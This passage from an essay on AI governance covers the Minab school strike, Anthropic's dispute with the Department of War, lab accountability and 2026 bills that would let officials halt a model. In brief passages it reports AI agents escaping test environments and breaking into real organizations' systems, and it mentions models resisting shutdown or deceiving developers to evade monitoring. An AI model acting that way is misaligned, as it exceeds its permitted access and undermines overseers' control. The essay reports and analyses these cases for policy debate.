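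These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If officers accepted a list of targets without checking it, the software may have worked as designed and they may still have relied on it too much. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike because, as Amodei has said, a person makes the final decision in such strikes. He said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. A lab that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot investigate a mistake like this one, so the public has to rely on the military's own investigation.

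So far, the military has not published its findings. It had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. On June 24, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." When more than two dozen senators demanded the results in July, a Pentagon official still said only that "the investigation is ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

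On October 15, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay private until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. They had nearly finished it months before. On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

Some of the delay has innocent explanations. The official in the CNN report said Central Command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Earlier investigations were slow too. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military took almost seven months to publish its report. But the American commander in Afghanistan acknowledged within days that US forces had hit the hospital by mistake. In 2021, the Pentagon admitted within three weeks that a drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians and no militants.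 In the Minab case, the president still doubted American responsibility after almost four months.

The families in Minab can do little to force an answer. American law generally bars suits for damages over wartime combat or over injuries in a foreign country. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and the State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

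The military may also be unable to learn much about AI from its mistakes. In March, a spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Commanders need that information to tell whether AI leads to more wrong targets or fewer. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

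AI could help check targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts suggested using software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might catch a school that has its own website.

Minab is only one case, and militaries made terrible mistakes long before AI. It is also weak evidence of how well officials correct decisions on model releases. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, which is fast for a government. But Anthropic had lawyers, daily talks with the department, and a product that many Americans wanted back. The families in Minab had none of these, so their case is the better test of whether officials correct errors when nobody influential is pressing them to.

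### The labs under the same tests

Nobody elected the people who run the labs. A board or founder appoints the chief executive. Customers can leave, but most people affected by a model are not its customers.

Anthropic has tried to explain itself more than most companies. In January 2026, it published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, calls it the most sophisticated corporate document of its kind but thinks it fails to address the main problem. Publishing the document lets people see what Anthropic has decided but gives them no part in deciding, so by these tests Anthropic does well on publicity and fails on authorization.

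Anthropic has tried one way to involve the public. In 2023, the company and a partner organization asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a model. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on Anthropic's list, and performed about as well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

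The experiment shows that a lab can consult the public with little loss in performance, but not that a survey would settle disputes like the one over Claude's military use. A thousand people can agree that a model should be impartial and still disagree about what it should do with a particular intercepted phone call. Anthropic also chose the method and could ignore the results.

The constitution may not apply to Claude's military versions either. Anthropic says it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The public can therefore read much less about how Claude should treat an intelligence officer than about how it should treat an ordinary user.

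The labs have been fairly open about some of their failures, much more so than the Pentagon has been about Minab. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It reported three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them.

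But a lab can also change its mind about what it owes the public. Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, the same month it was refusing to let the Department of War remove two limits from a contract.

There is a reasonable argument for dropping such a promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a lab that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A pledge the company would not keep under pressure might also mislead people who relied on it. Still, the people the pledge was meant to protect had no say in the change. California requires large developers to publish and justify major changes to their safety frameworks, but does not let anyone reject those changes.

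In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the dropped commitments. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By November 24, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

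The signers disagree so much about AI that their statement is poor evidence of what they want Anthropic to do instead. But it illustrates how little critics can require of a lab. They can embarrass it, perhaps at an awkward moment before it sells shares to the public, but it can carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about outside evaluators of most labs, who can ask questions, warn or publish but cannot stop a lab from going ahead.

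Rost gives the labs' voluntary commitments failing grades on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. The grades are one person's judgments, which Rost asks other researchers to test, but the reasons for them are easy to check. Labs write their own commitments, decide whether they have met them, and revise them when they like. Rost notes that when Anthropic changed its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or impose consequences.

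The same paper also provides some support for letting the state decide. Rost rates the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory committee meetings, and can order recalls. So a government can control access to a dangerous product without keeping its standards secret.

### Who can check the officials?

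Supporters of the doctrine can fairly reply that even if officials have behaved badly, Americans have several ways to stop them. Voters can remove the president's party, an inspector general can investigate a department, Congress can cut its budget or impeach its secretary, and a court can overturn its orders. None of these checks applies directly to a lab's board. Congress can summon a chief executive and a court can hear a lawsuit, but neither can fire a lab's directors just because the public dislikes a model's values. At Anthropic, a trust can choose a majority of the board, and its trustees choose their own successors.

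Some of these checks worked in 2026. Judge Lin blocked measures against Anthropic less than a month after the formal designation. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the Minab strike. The Pentagon's inspector general had already faulted Hegseth in December 2025 for sending sensitive information about planned strikes through Signal, a commercial messaging app. Republicans also suffered defeats in the midterms, and according to O'Connor, even Trump and Vice President JD Vance have partly attributed those defeats to the war.

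The last example also shows how secrecy weakens elections as a check on the government. Voters could punish the administration for a war they disliked, but they voted without the Pentagon's account of the worst known American mistake in it. If Bloomberg's report is right, officials knew this and chose to delay the account's release. An election is also an imprecise way to judge AI policy, because each vote covers many issues. A voter may think Commerce was right about Fable 5 and Hegseth was wrong about Minab, but care more about gasoline prices than either.

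Congress has similar trouble. The senators who demanded the Minab findings were in the minority, so they could write a letter but not issue a subpoena alone. Their party can campaign on the issue, but campaigning is slower and depends on what the press uncovers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that "minimal transparency" about the military's use of AI has protected it from public scrutiny and legislative oversight. Members of Congress cannot easily question a program if they do not know which systems it uses or how well those systems work.

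An inspector general's job security depends on the president. In January 2025, Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate them. The Pentagon office's later report on Hegseth suggests that its staff can still do critical work, though the firing may make the next inspector general more cautious.

Courts also defer to officials who cite national security, as the D.C. Circuit did, so judicial review is weakest in the cases where the doctrine would give the state the most authority. Some deference is sensible, because judges know less than officers about what a weapon needs to do. But a judge who defers for that reason is relying on the executive to share what it knows, and the public record on Minab gives little reason to expect that it will.

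Despite these weaknesses, officials are still more accountable to voters than a lab is. Voters can elect a new Congress that demands the Minab report or a new president who publishes it, but they could not make Anthropic restore its pause commitments unless Congress first passed a law. The objection weakens a narrower version of the doctrine, in which the secretary of war or the commerce secretary has the final say and the other branches are expected to stay out of it.

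American opinion does not clearly favor either side. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew surveyed them in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

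Pew asked a similar question in spring 2025, after Trump had returned to office. It found that 44 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats, by 54 percent to 36. Some respondents were probably judging the president more than the institution. If so, many who would give the state the final say under one president would object under the next. Both surveys predate the Anthropic dispute, and neither asked who should prevail when officials and a lab disagree.

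### Users who vote for neither

A nurse in Toronto who used Fable 5 in June could not vote for the president whose administration restricted it or for the directors of the company that turned it off. Even if American officials partly meet the test of authorization at home, they don't meet it at all for her. She also had no right to a hearing. Canadian voters can only choose the government that could complain to Washington on her behalf.

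In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Ross Douthat treats the suspension as a warning to every other country. He argues that if whole economies come to run on models built and regulated in America, the US government "will control the on-off switch". He expects governments and AI companies to keep struggling over who rules at home, and most countries to keep trying to preserve some independence from the United States and China.

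Douthat admits that this may be too gloomy. Ordinary trade may continue, European countries may have other technologies that America needs, and open models may stay competitive. The last possibility matters most to the nurse, because a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it whatever Commerce decides. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that middle powers can preserve some choice by working together.

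Foreigners had little protection in the military dispute either. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals, a practice that has worried American allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. If the office in the example of the million location trails had bought records from phones in Munich, neither lab's limit would have applied.

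Rosen warns that the supply chain designation could also cause legal and financial trouble for NATO members and other close partners that had built Anthropic's models into shared systems. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, gets access to the models mainly through Palantir. A British official could have carefully chosen and tested Claude, then had to replace it because of a contract dispute in Washington.

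A foreign government can restrict an American AI model more easily than it can keep one available. The European Union passed its AI Act through an elected parliament, and Rost considers it the most democratically authorized AI regulation in the world. The Act lets regulators restrict a model sold in Europe, but they cannot make an American company keep supplying a model that the US government has told it to withdraw.

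In its public offers to allies, such as the one Kratsios made in New Delhi, Washington has said more about buying American technology than about keeping access to it. The exemption Commerce granted in June for some foreign employees gave no assurance to foreign customers in general.

Foreign trust was limited even before the suspension. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 37 percent across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the European Union and 27 percent for China.

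A useful assurance would have to cover the next suspension. Washington could, for instance, promise allies a period of notice or let existing foreign customers keep a model while officials review it. Thirty days' notice would give a hospital in Lyon time to move to another system. Officials would struggle to keep that promise if they believed criminals were already using the model to attack hospitals.

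## The objection from a firm's control over its product

Another objection to the sovereign AI doctrine is that frontier AI is a company's product. Anthropic built Claude, so perhaps Anthropic should decide what people may do with it. Defenders of this view make at least four arguments for it, which they often conflate.

A locksmith whose landlord client asks her to open a tenant's door could make all four arguments. She could say that she chooses her own jobs, that opening the door would be wrong, that the old lock will break if she forces it, or that nobody will stay in the trade if landlords can order locksmiths around. The landlord could answer the first by calling another locksmith, the second by telling her to keep her morals to herself, the third by agreeing to pay for a new lock, and the fourth by pointing out that the town has plenty of locksmiths.

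The arguments in the Anthropic litigation were about freedom of contract, conscience and speech, knowledge, and incentives. Outside groups filed more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic. According to Thayer, the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

### Terms a buyer can refuse

Freedom of contract lets a seller choose its terms and a buyer go elsewhere. Four trade associations relied on this principle in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They pointed out that Congress has told agencies for more than thirty years to buy commercial products wherever practicable. Agencies should also accept ordinary commercial terms, adding only clauses that the law requires or that match normal commercial practice. Congress wanted to spare the government the cost and delay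 of having products designed from scratch. The associations argued that nothing in procurement law lets the Department of War turn a disagreement over such terms into a finding of supply chain risk.

The America First Policy Institute answered that a vendor's conditions on a critical technology can create an operational risk whatever the vendor's motives, and the D.C. Circuit largely agreed. The law on commercial terms doesn't support the sellers' objection either, because the preference it sets doesn't apply when commercial products won't meet the need.

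Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary lab that sold the Navy a model for finding software flaws, has a two-year contract that forbids using the model to break into other people's networks. The Navy agreed to that ban and must respect it while the contract lasts. But federal contracts normally let the government end them early for its own convenience, so the Navy could leave after six months if it paid for the work done. Larkspur couldn't claim the profit it expected from the other eighteen months, and it would have no right to a new contract.

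Anthropic accepted all of this. Reason (2026) reported that Anthropic said in its complaint that the government did not have to use its products. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists ordinary tools the Department could have used instead of a designation, such as ending contracts, negotiating the removal of a subcontractor, or declining to award future work.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 shows how this works when neither side tries to punish the other. Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter, quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". That June, Google said it would let the contract expire the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon lost Google as a supplier for a few years,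 but Maven kept growing with other companies, including Palantir. Google dropped its ban on weapons in February 2025, and its Gemini later became the first model on the GenAI.mil portal.

A buyer can also choose what its contractors use on its own work. A homeowner can tell a builder not to install a certain brand of insulation, and the Department can likewise bar a contractor from using Claude to write radar software for it. Freedom of contract therefore gives Anthropic little protection against exclusion from military work. It is a much better argument against the secondary boycott, which covered sales unrelated to the military.

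In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warns that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Whether exclusion is a punishment or just a buyer's choice depends largely on the motive, which freedom of contract does not cover.

### Conscience and speech

The First Amendment does deal with motive. The fullest account of how it applies is FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the free-speech group filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other organizations. The brief argues that the government punished Anthropic for its opinions and, separately, that Claude's design is itself a form of expression, so the government may not force Anthropic to change it.

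The claim about punishment is stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether an AI model can be speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler lost his contract after criticizing his county's commissioners. The Supreme Court held that officials may not end a contract in retaliation for speech, even if the contractor had no right to keep it. Under that rule, a department may drop a supplier because it dislikes the terms, but not because the chief executive wrote an essay. FIRE relies on the case to argue that even an ordinary decision to drop Anthropic would be suspect if retaliation was the reason.

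This protects a critic more than freedom of contract does, but it doesn't oblige the government to accept the limits the critic argues for. If an official had read Anthropic's usage policy, found it unsuitable and quietly bought another model, Amodei would have had no case. The two courts disagreed over which description fits Hegseth's actions.

The claim about Claude's design depends on the comparison between training a model and editing a newspaper. Suppose Claude had a safeguard against searching social media for criticism of the government and identifying the anonymous people who posted it. If the Pentagon made Anthropic remove that safeguard, FIRE would call this compelled silence.

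But the Pentagon's main demand was for new contract terms, which would not have changed what Claude writes. The Justice Department argued in March that refusing a contract term is conduct, and that treating it as speech would bring every commercial deal under the First Amendment. That argument seems right about the usage policy, but it would be weaker as a defense of an order to retrain the model.

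In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) cites a different precedent, *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). A web designer wanted to make custom wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force her to create work expressing a message she rejected. The ruling depended on the sites being custom-made. By that logic, a lab has a stronger claim to refuse when an agency wants a specially trained model than when it wants the one anyone can buy.

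Apple's fight with the FBI in 2016 came closest to testing the point. A married couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone that the county had issued to the husband, who worked for it. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to disable a feature that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong passcodes. The Justice Department asked for a delay the day before the hearing on Apple's objections, then dropped the case because an outside party had unlocked the phone for the FBI, so no court ruled on Apple's speech argument in that case. In 2018 the department's inspector general found that the FBI had not checked with all its technical staff before going to court, and that one of its units knew of a vendor who had nearly finished a way to unlock the phone.

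The government had to tell Apple to build something new, but it only had to tell Anthropic to stop objecting. An objection can still be a matter of conscience. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". American draft law offers a rough comparison. It excuses people whose moral or religious beliefs forbid them to fight in any war, but in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court refused to excuse those who object only to a particular war. Anthropic resembles the second group, since it was willing to support offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence work. But unlike a draftee, a company is normally free to turn down military work, so it can be selective without an exemption.

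The government's answer to the argument from conscience, according to Lawfare's summary of the July hearing before Judge Lin, was a worry that "undisclosed guardrails" reflecting Anthropic's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. That is a good reason to insist that a lab disclose every limit it has built into a model. It is a weaker objection to the two limits in dispute, because the Department had read them and worked under them for months.

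### What the maker knows

Anthropic also argued that Claude was not good enough for some of the work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that language models can act in ways their makers did not intend, and that the risk grows when they work with little human supervision. Anthropic told the Department that a mistake by Claude in lethal autonomous warfare could kill American troops or civilians. It was also concerned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

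Employees of Anthropic's competitors backed the claim about weapons. Nearly 50 people at Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Fortune, 2026), wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*). They wrote in a personal capacity, and their support is more credible because their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion.

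The Department could answer that it tests every model before installing it, so it can measure reliability itself. It also knows how the military uses Claude, which Anthropic can't directly see. Anthropic may know that the model misreads blurry images without knowing whether a particular unit relies on them. The D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

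The law on defective military equipment divides the work in a similar way. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, claiming among other things that the escape hatch opened outward and would not move against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The Court included the last condition because manufacturers might otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

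Under that rule, the company has to say what it knows, and the government decides whether to accept the risk. Anthropic's reliability claim is likewise a very good reason for the Department to listen, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's judgment should prevail after the Department has listened and disagreed.

A decent reply is that a warning only helps if somebody acts on it, and officials reportedly ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. A lab that expects its customer to ignore a warning might fairly want something stronger, such as a contract term requiring a named official to accept the risk in writing. It could also refuse to sell the model for that use. But then it would be relying on freedom of contract, and its knowledge of the model would only be its reason for refusing.

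A limit based on knowledge should also expire when the facts change. Amodei described some uses as beyond what "today's technology" could safely do, and models improve quickly. The two sides could have agreed to end the ban on autonomous weapons once Claude passed a reliability test. That approach could not have worked for the surveillance ban, because Anthropic's main worry there was that the law lagged behind what AI makes possible, and a more accurate model would widen that gap.

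### Would companies stay away?

In the argument from incentives, the trade associations predicted that technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth it if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a finding of supply chain risk. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that Microsoft said the designation would make the Pentagon's suppliers plan for a danger they had not faced before. Former service secretaries and senior officers feared that the military would end up with worse technology.

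TechNet gives some idea of how hard it would be for companies to stop using Claude. Companies use it to write code throughout their products, and they often can't tell afterwards which lines it helped with. Some said replacing it would take at least six months. Others use it to find security holes, so removing it could leave the military's software less secure for a while. The Department gave itself 180 days to comply, but the associations said it was pressing contractors to start within days or weeks.

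But the sudden exclusion caused most of these harms. If the Department had simply insisted on an "any lawful use" clause and let its agreement with Anthropic lapse, contractors could have kept using Claude. The briefs are much better evidence against the designation than against the clause.

The government answered that it had plenty of other vendors, and events so far have supported that. Microsoft itself was among the eight companies that agreed in May to work on classified systems. Companies that dislike the risk may leave gradually or charge more to stay, but there is no sign yet of an exodus.

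The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) asks for something narrower than vendors' control over their terms. It accepts that the Pentagon needs strong powers over its supply chain and urges the court to preserve them, but it objects to excluding a company without the findings that Congress required, especially the finding that no less intrusive measure would do. A company could probably accept a power limited by those findings, since it would know in advance what might trigger it and would have a chance to respond.

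The more serious risk may be that companies keep selling to the government but say less about their products' dangers. Anthropic pointed out in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms. An honest lab that wanted to avoid trouble might do the same. Its engineers might know that their model confuses ambulances with troop carriers in snow, but its sales team might keep quiet after seeing what happened to a competitor that put its doubts in writing. The Google and OpenAI employees warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage open discussion of AI's risks. The Supreme Court was concerned about the same kind of silence when it required military contractors to disclose dangers.

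### Drugs and satellites

Google and Apple each refused to do a particular piece of work, whereas Anthropic wanted to limit how a government used a product it had already received. Several drug companies and SpaceX had earlier done the same.

In 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of an anesthetic used in executions, stopped producing it after Italy objected to its plans to make the drug there. Later that year the Danish company Lundbeck told distributors to stop supplying prisons with another drug, pentobarbital. Pfizer put similar restrictions on seven drugs in 2016. These companies were making it harder for states to carry out laws that elected legislatures had passed. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2015, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether judges should tolerate a "guerrilla war against the death penalty".

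No court made the companies sell. One of them, Alvogen, persuaded a Nevada judge to halt an execution in 2018 on the day it was scheduled, after accusing the state of obtaining the company's sedative by deception. But states continued to carry out executions by buying drugs from pharmacies that mix them to order, passing laws to keep suppliers' names secret, and turning to other methods. Alabama carried out the first execution by nitrogen gas in 2024.

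Some of the substitutes may have been worse. In 2014 Oklahoma could not get its usual drugs and used the sedative midazolam to execute Clayton Lockett. He writhed and groaned, and died about 43 minutes after the execution began. State investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line, so the drug may not have been the cause. Still, a similar problem could arise with AI. If the most cautious lab refuses to let the Department use its model in autonomous weapons, the Department may build them with a less reliable one. The refusal would keep the lab's model out of the weapons but could put civilians in more danger.

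SpaceX's limits on Starlink, its satellite internet service, had more immediate effects. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 the company said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

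Musk was judging how Russia would react to an attack, and he had no special expertise in that. He was not claiming to know something about his satellites that the Ukrainians didn't. When he refused to extend coverage, he was at least declining to supply something new. Cutting off soldiers in the middle of an offensive, if it happened, would be far harder to defend, because they had planned around a service they already had.

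The Pentagon dealt with the problem by buying the service. In June 2023 it confirmed that it had contracted SpaceX to provide Starlink for Ukraine, but it kept the details secret. SpaceX also sells governments a separate service called Starshield. A state with enough money can often buy the control it wants, so it has less need to compel firms.

### When private control weakens

Freedom of contract protects only the seller when the buyer has no other supplier or substitute. SpaceX had much more power over its customers than the drug companies had over theirs. A prison that couldn't get one drug could look for another, but a Ukrainian unit without Starlink might have had no way to talk to its headquarters.

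The trade associations' brief partly weakens the case for its own side. To show how much harm the designation was doing, TechNet said that Claude had a "pervasive, foundational role" in many companies' products and that some had found no substitute for parts of their work. If so, those companies would also have had to accept whatever limits Anthropic set, at least until they could rebuild. The Department says it fears this kind of dependence. Lockheed Martin, which expected little disruption, was evidently in a better position. The obvious remedy is to line up a second supplier before anyone has to override the first one's limits.

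Public funding can also strengthen the state's claim. Under the Pentagon's usual rules on technical data, the government's rights depend partly on who paid for the development. If taxpayers paid for all of it, the government can generally use the data as it likes, but if the company paid, the government has far fewer rights. Anthropic built Claude with private money. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its agreement with the Department was for integrating AI across the organization. The government therefore has a weak claim to control Claude, though it would have a strong claim to control a model trained at public expense.

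Danger to third parties limits a company's right to sell a product more than its right to refuse to sell it. A city can stop a factory from making explosives next to a school, but the danger gives the city no reason to order the factory to make more. Such danger can therefore justify the state in delaying a model's release, but not in removing a lab's restrictions on how the model is used.

The law has an old model for the last case, a product that works as infrastructure. English and American courts long required common carriers, such as ferries and later railroads, to serve anyone who could pay, at reasonable rates and without unfair discrimination. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to Chicago's grain elevators in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Nine firms controlled the elevators through which much of the West's grain had to pass, and the Court let Illinois cap their prices. Congress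 later put common-carrier duties on telephone companies, which can't cut off customers for their opinions.

Claude doesn't fit the common carrier category well. In 1976, the D.C. Circuit held that a business is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal with a customer and on what terms. Anyone can sign up for the public version of Claude, but Anthropic negotiates terms with national security customers separately. Claude also writes new text, whereas a carrier delivers what the customer gives it. In January 2025, another federal appeals court held that even internet access providers are not common carriers under current law, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new statute to cover AI labs.

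The Department of War might not like the terms it would get if Anthropic were treated as a common carrier. A common carrier has to offer everyone the same published terms, and Anthropic's ordinary usage policy is stricter than the one the Department rejected. The duty to serve would guarantee the military a supply of Claude, but it would not by itself give the military an "any lawful use" clause.

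A regulator could strike out terms it found unreasonable, as a 2009 dispute over chlorine suggests. Union Pacific wanted to be excused from hauling the gas on some long routes, because a ruptured tank car can kill people for miles around and the customers could buy chlorine closer to home. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, said Union Pacific had to provide the service. Railroads may still impose reasonable safety requirements on such cargo.

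By that standard, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have a fair chance of surviving while Claude remained unreliable, since it resembles a rule requiring sound tank cars. The surveillance limit would be harder to defend, because a carrier normally can't refuse lawful cargo on the ground that the law should forbid it. A shipper who thinks a railroad's conditions are unreasonable can challenge them before the board and then in court, but no agency hears such disputes about AI.

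## Laws that would settle who decides

Several proposals from 2026 would have Congress set up a process for disputes between officials and AI labs. They would replace private letters with general rules that a lab, a hospital or a voter could read in advance. To settle these disputes, a law has to specify who decides whether a model stays on the market, by what standard, on what evidence and for how long, and who hears an appeal.

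None of these proposals had become federal law by early December. The leading bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still pending there, and no later vote is known. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would require labs to submit the most capable models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend fixes, but could not approve or block the release. The lab would decide, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty.

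This is slightly at odds with OpenAI's statement that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. The government would write the rules, but each lab would judge whether its own model was safe enough to sell. Publicity would still put some pressure on the lab, since few companies would want to launch a model after publishing a finding that it helps people build weapons.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in a critique with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She points out that the deadline makes the test only as strong as CAISI's staffing. A lab in a hurry would benefit if CAISI's examiners were overworked. She also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term.

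The Great American AI Act relies on private auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft in June. It is 269 pages long, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Labs with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check whether the framework was good enough and whether they had followed it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

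The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists no emergency power to halt a model. A court could restrain a lab that broke the rules, but if a lab obeyed them all and its model still proved dangerous, officials would again have to improvise with export controls.

### Who could stop a model

Three later texts do include a power to stop a model. Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House on July 23, 2026. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Anthropic wrote the third text and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on October 16.

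| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of commerce | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge, after Commerce files a petition |
| Standard | A present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | A listed incident has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
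| Evidence | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A determination that the incident occurred | A detailed case, which the judge weighs without deferring to Commerce |
| How long | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No expiry date | Presumably for the judge to set |
| Appeal | A hearing at Commerce, then a court once the longer order is in place | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Presumably the ordinary appeals courts |

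The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue over any order based on that risk that was issued outside the procedure. This would prevent most improvised restrictions, but an official could still give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies. One of the two provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in June was about foreign military intelligence.

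The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. The bill could therefore miss some of the most dangerous models, which it is meant to cover, because labs keep learning to train more capable models with the same computing power.

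A blog post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that officials would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Labs would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, and most kinds of incident would be reportable even if they caused no harm. For instance, Commerce might learn that a model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but could not suspend the model unless there was a threat of catastrophe.

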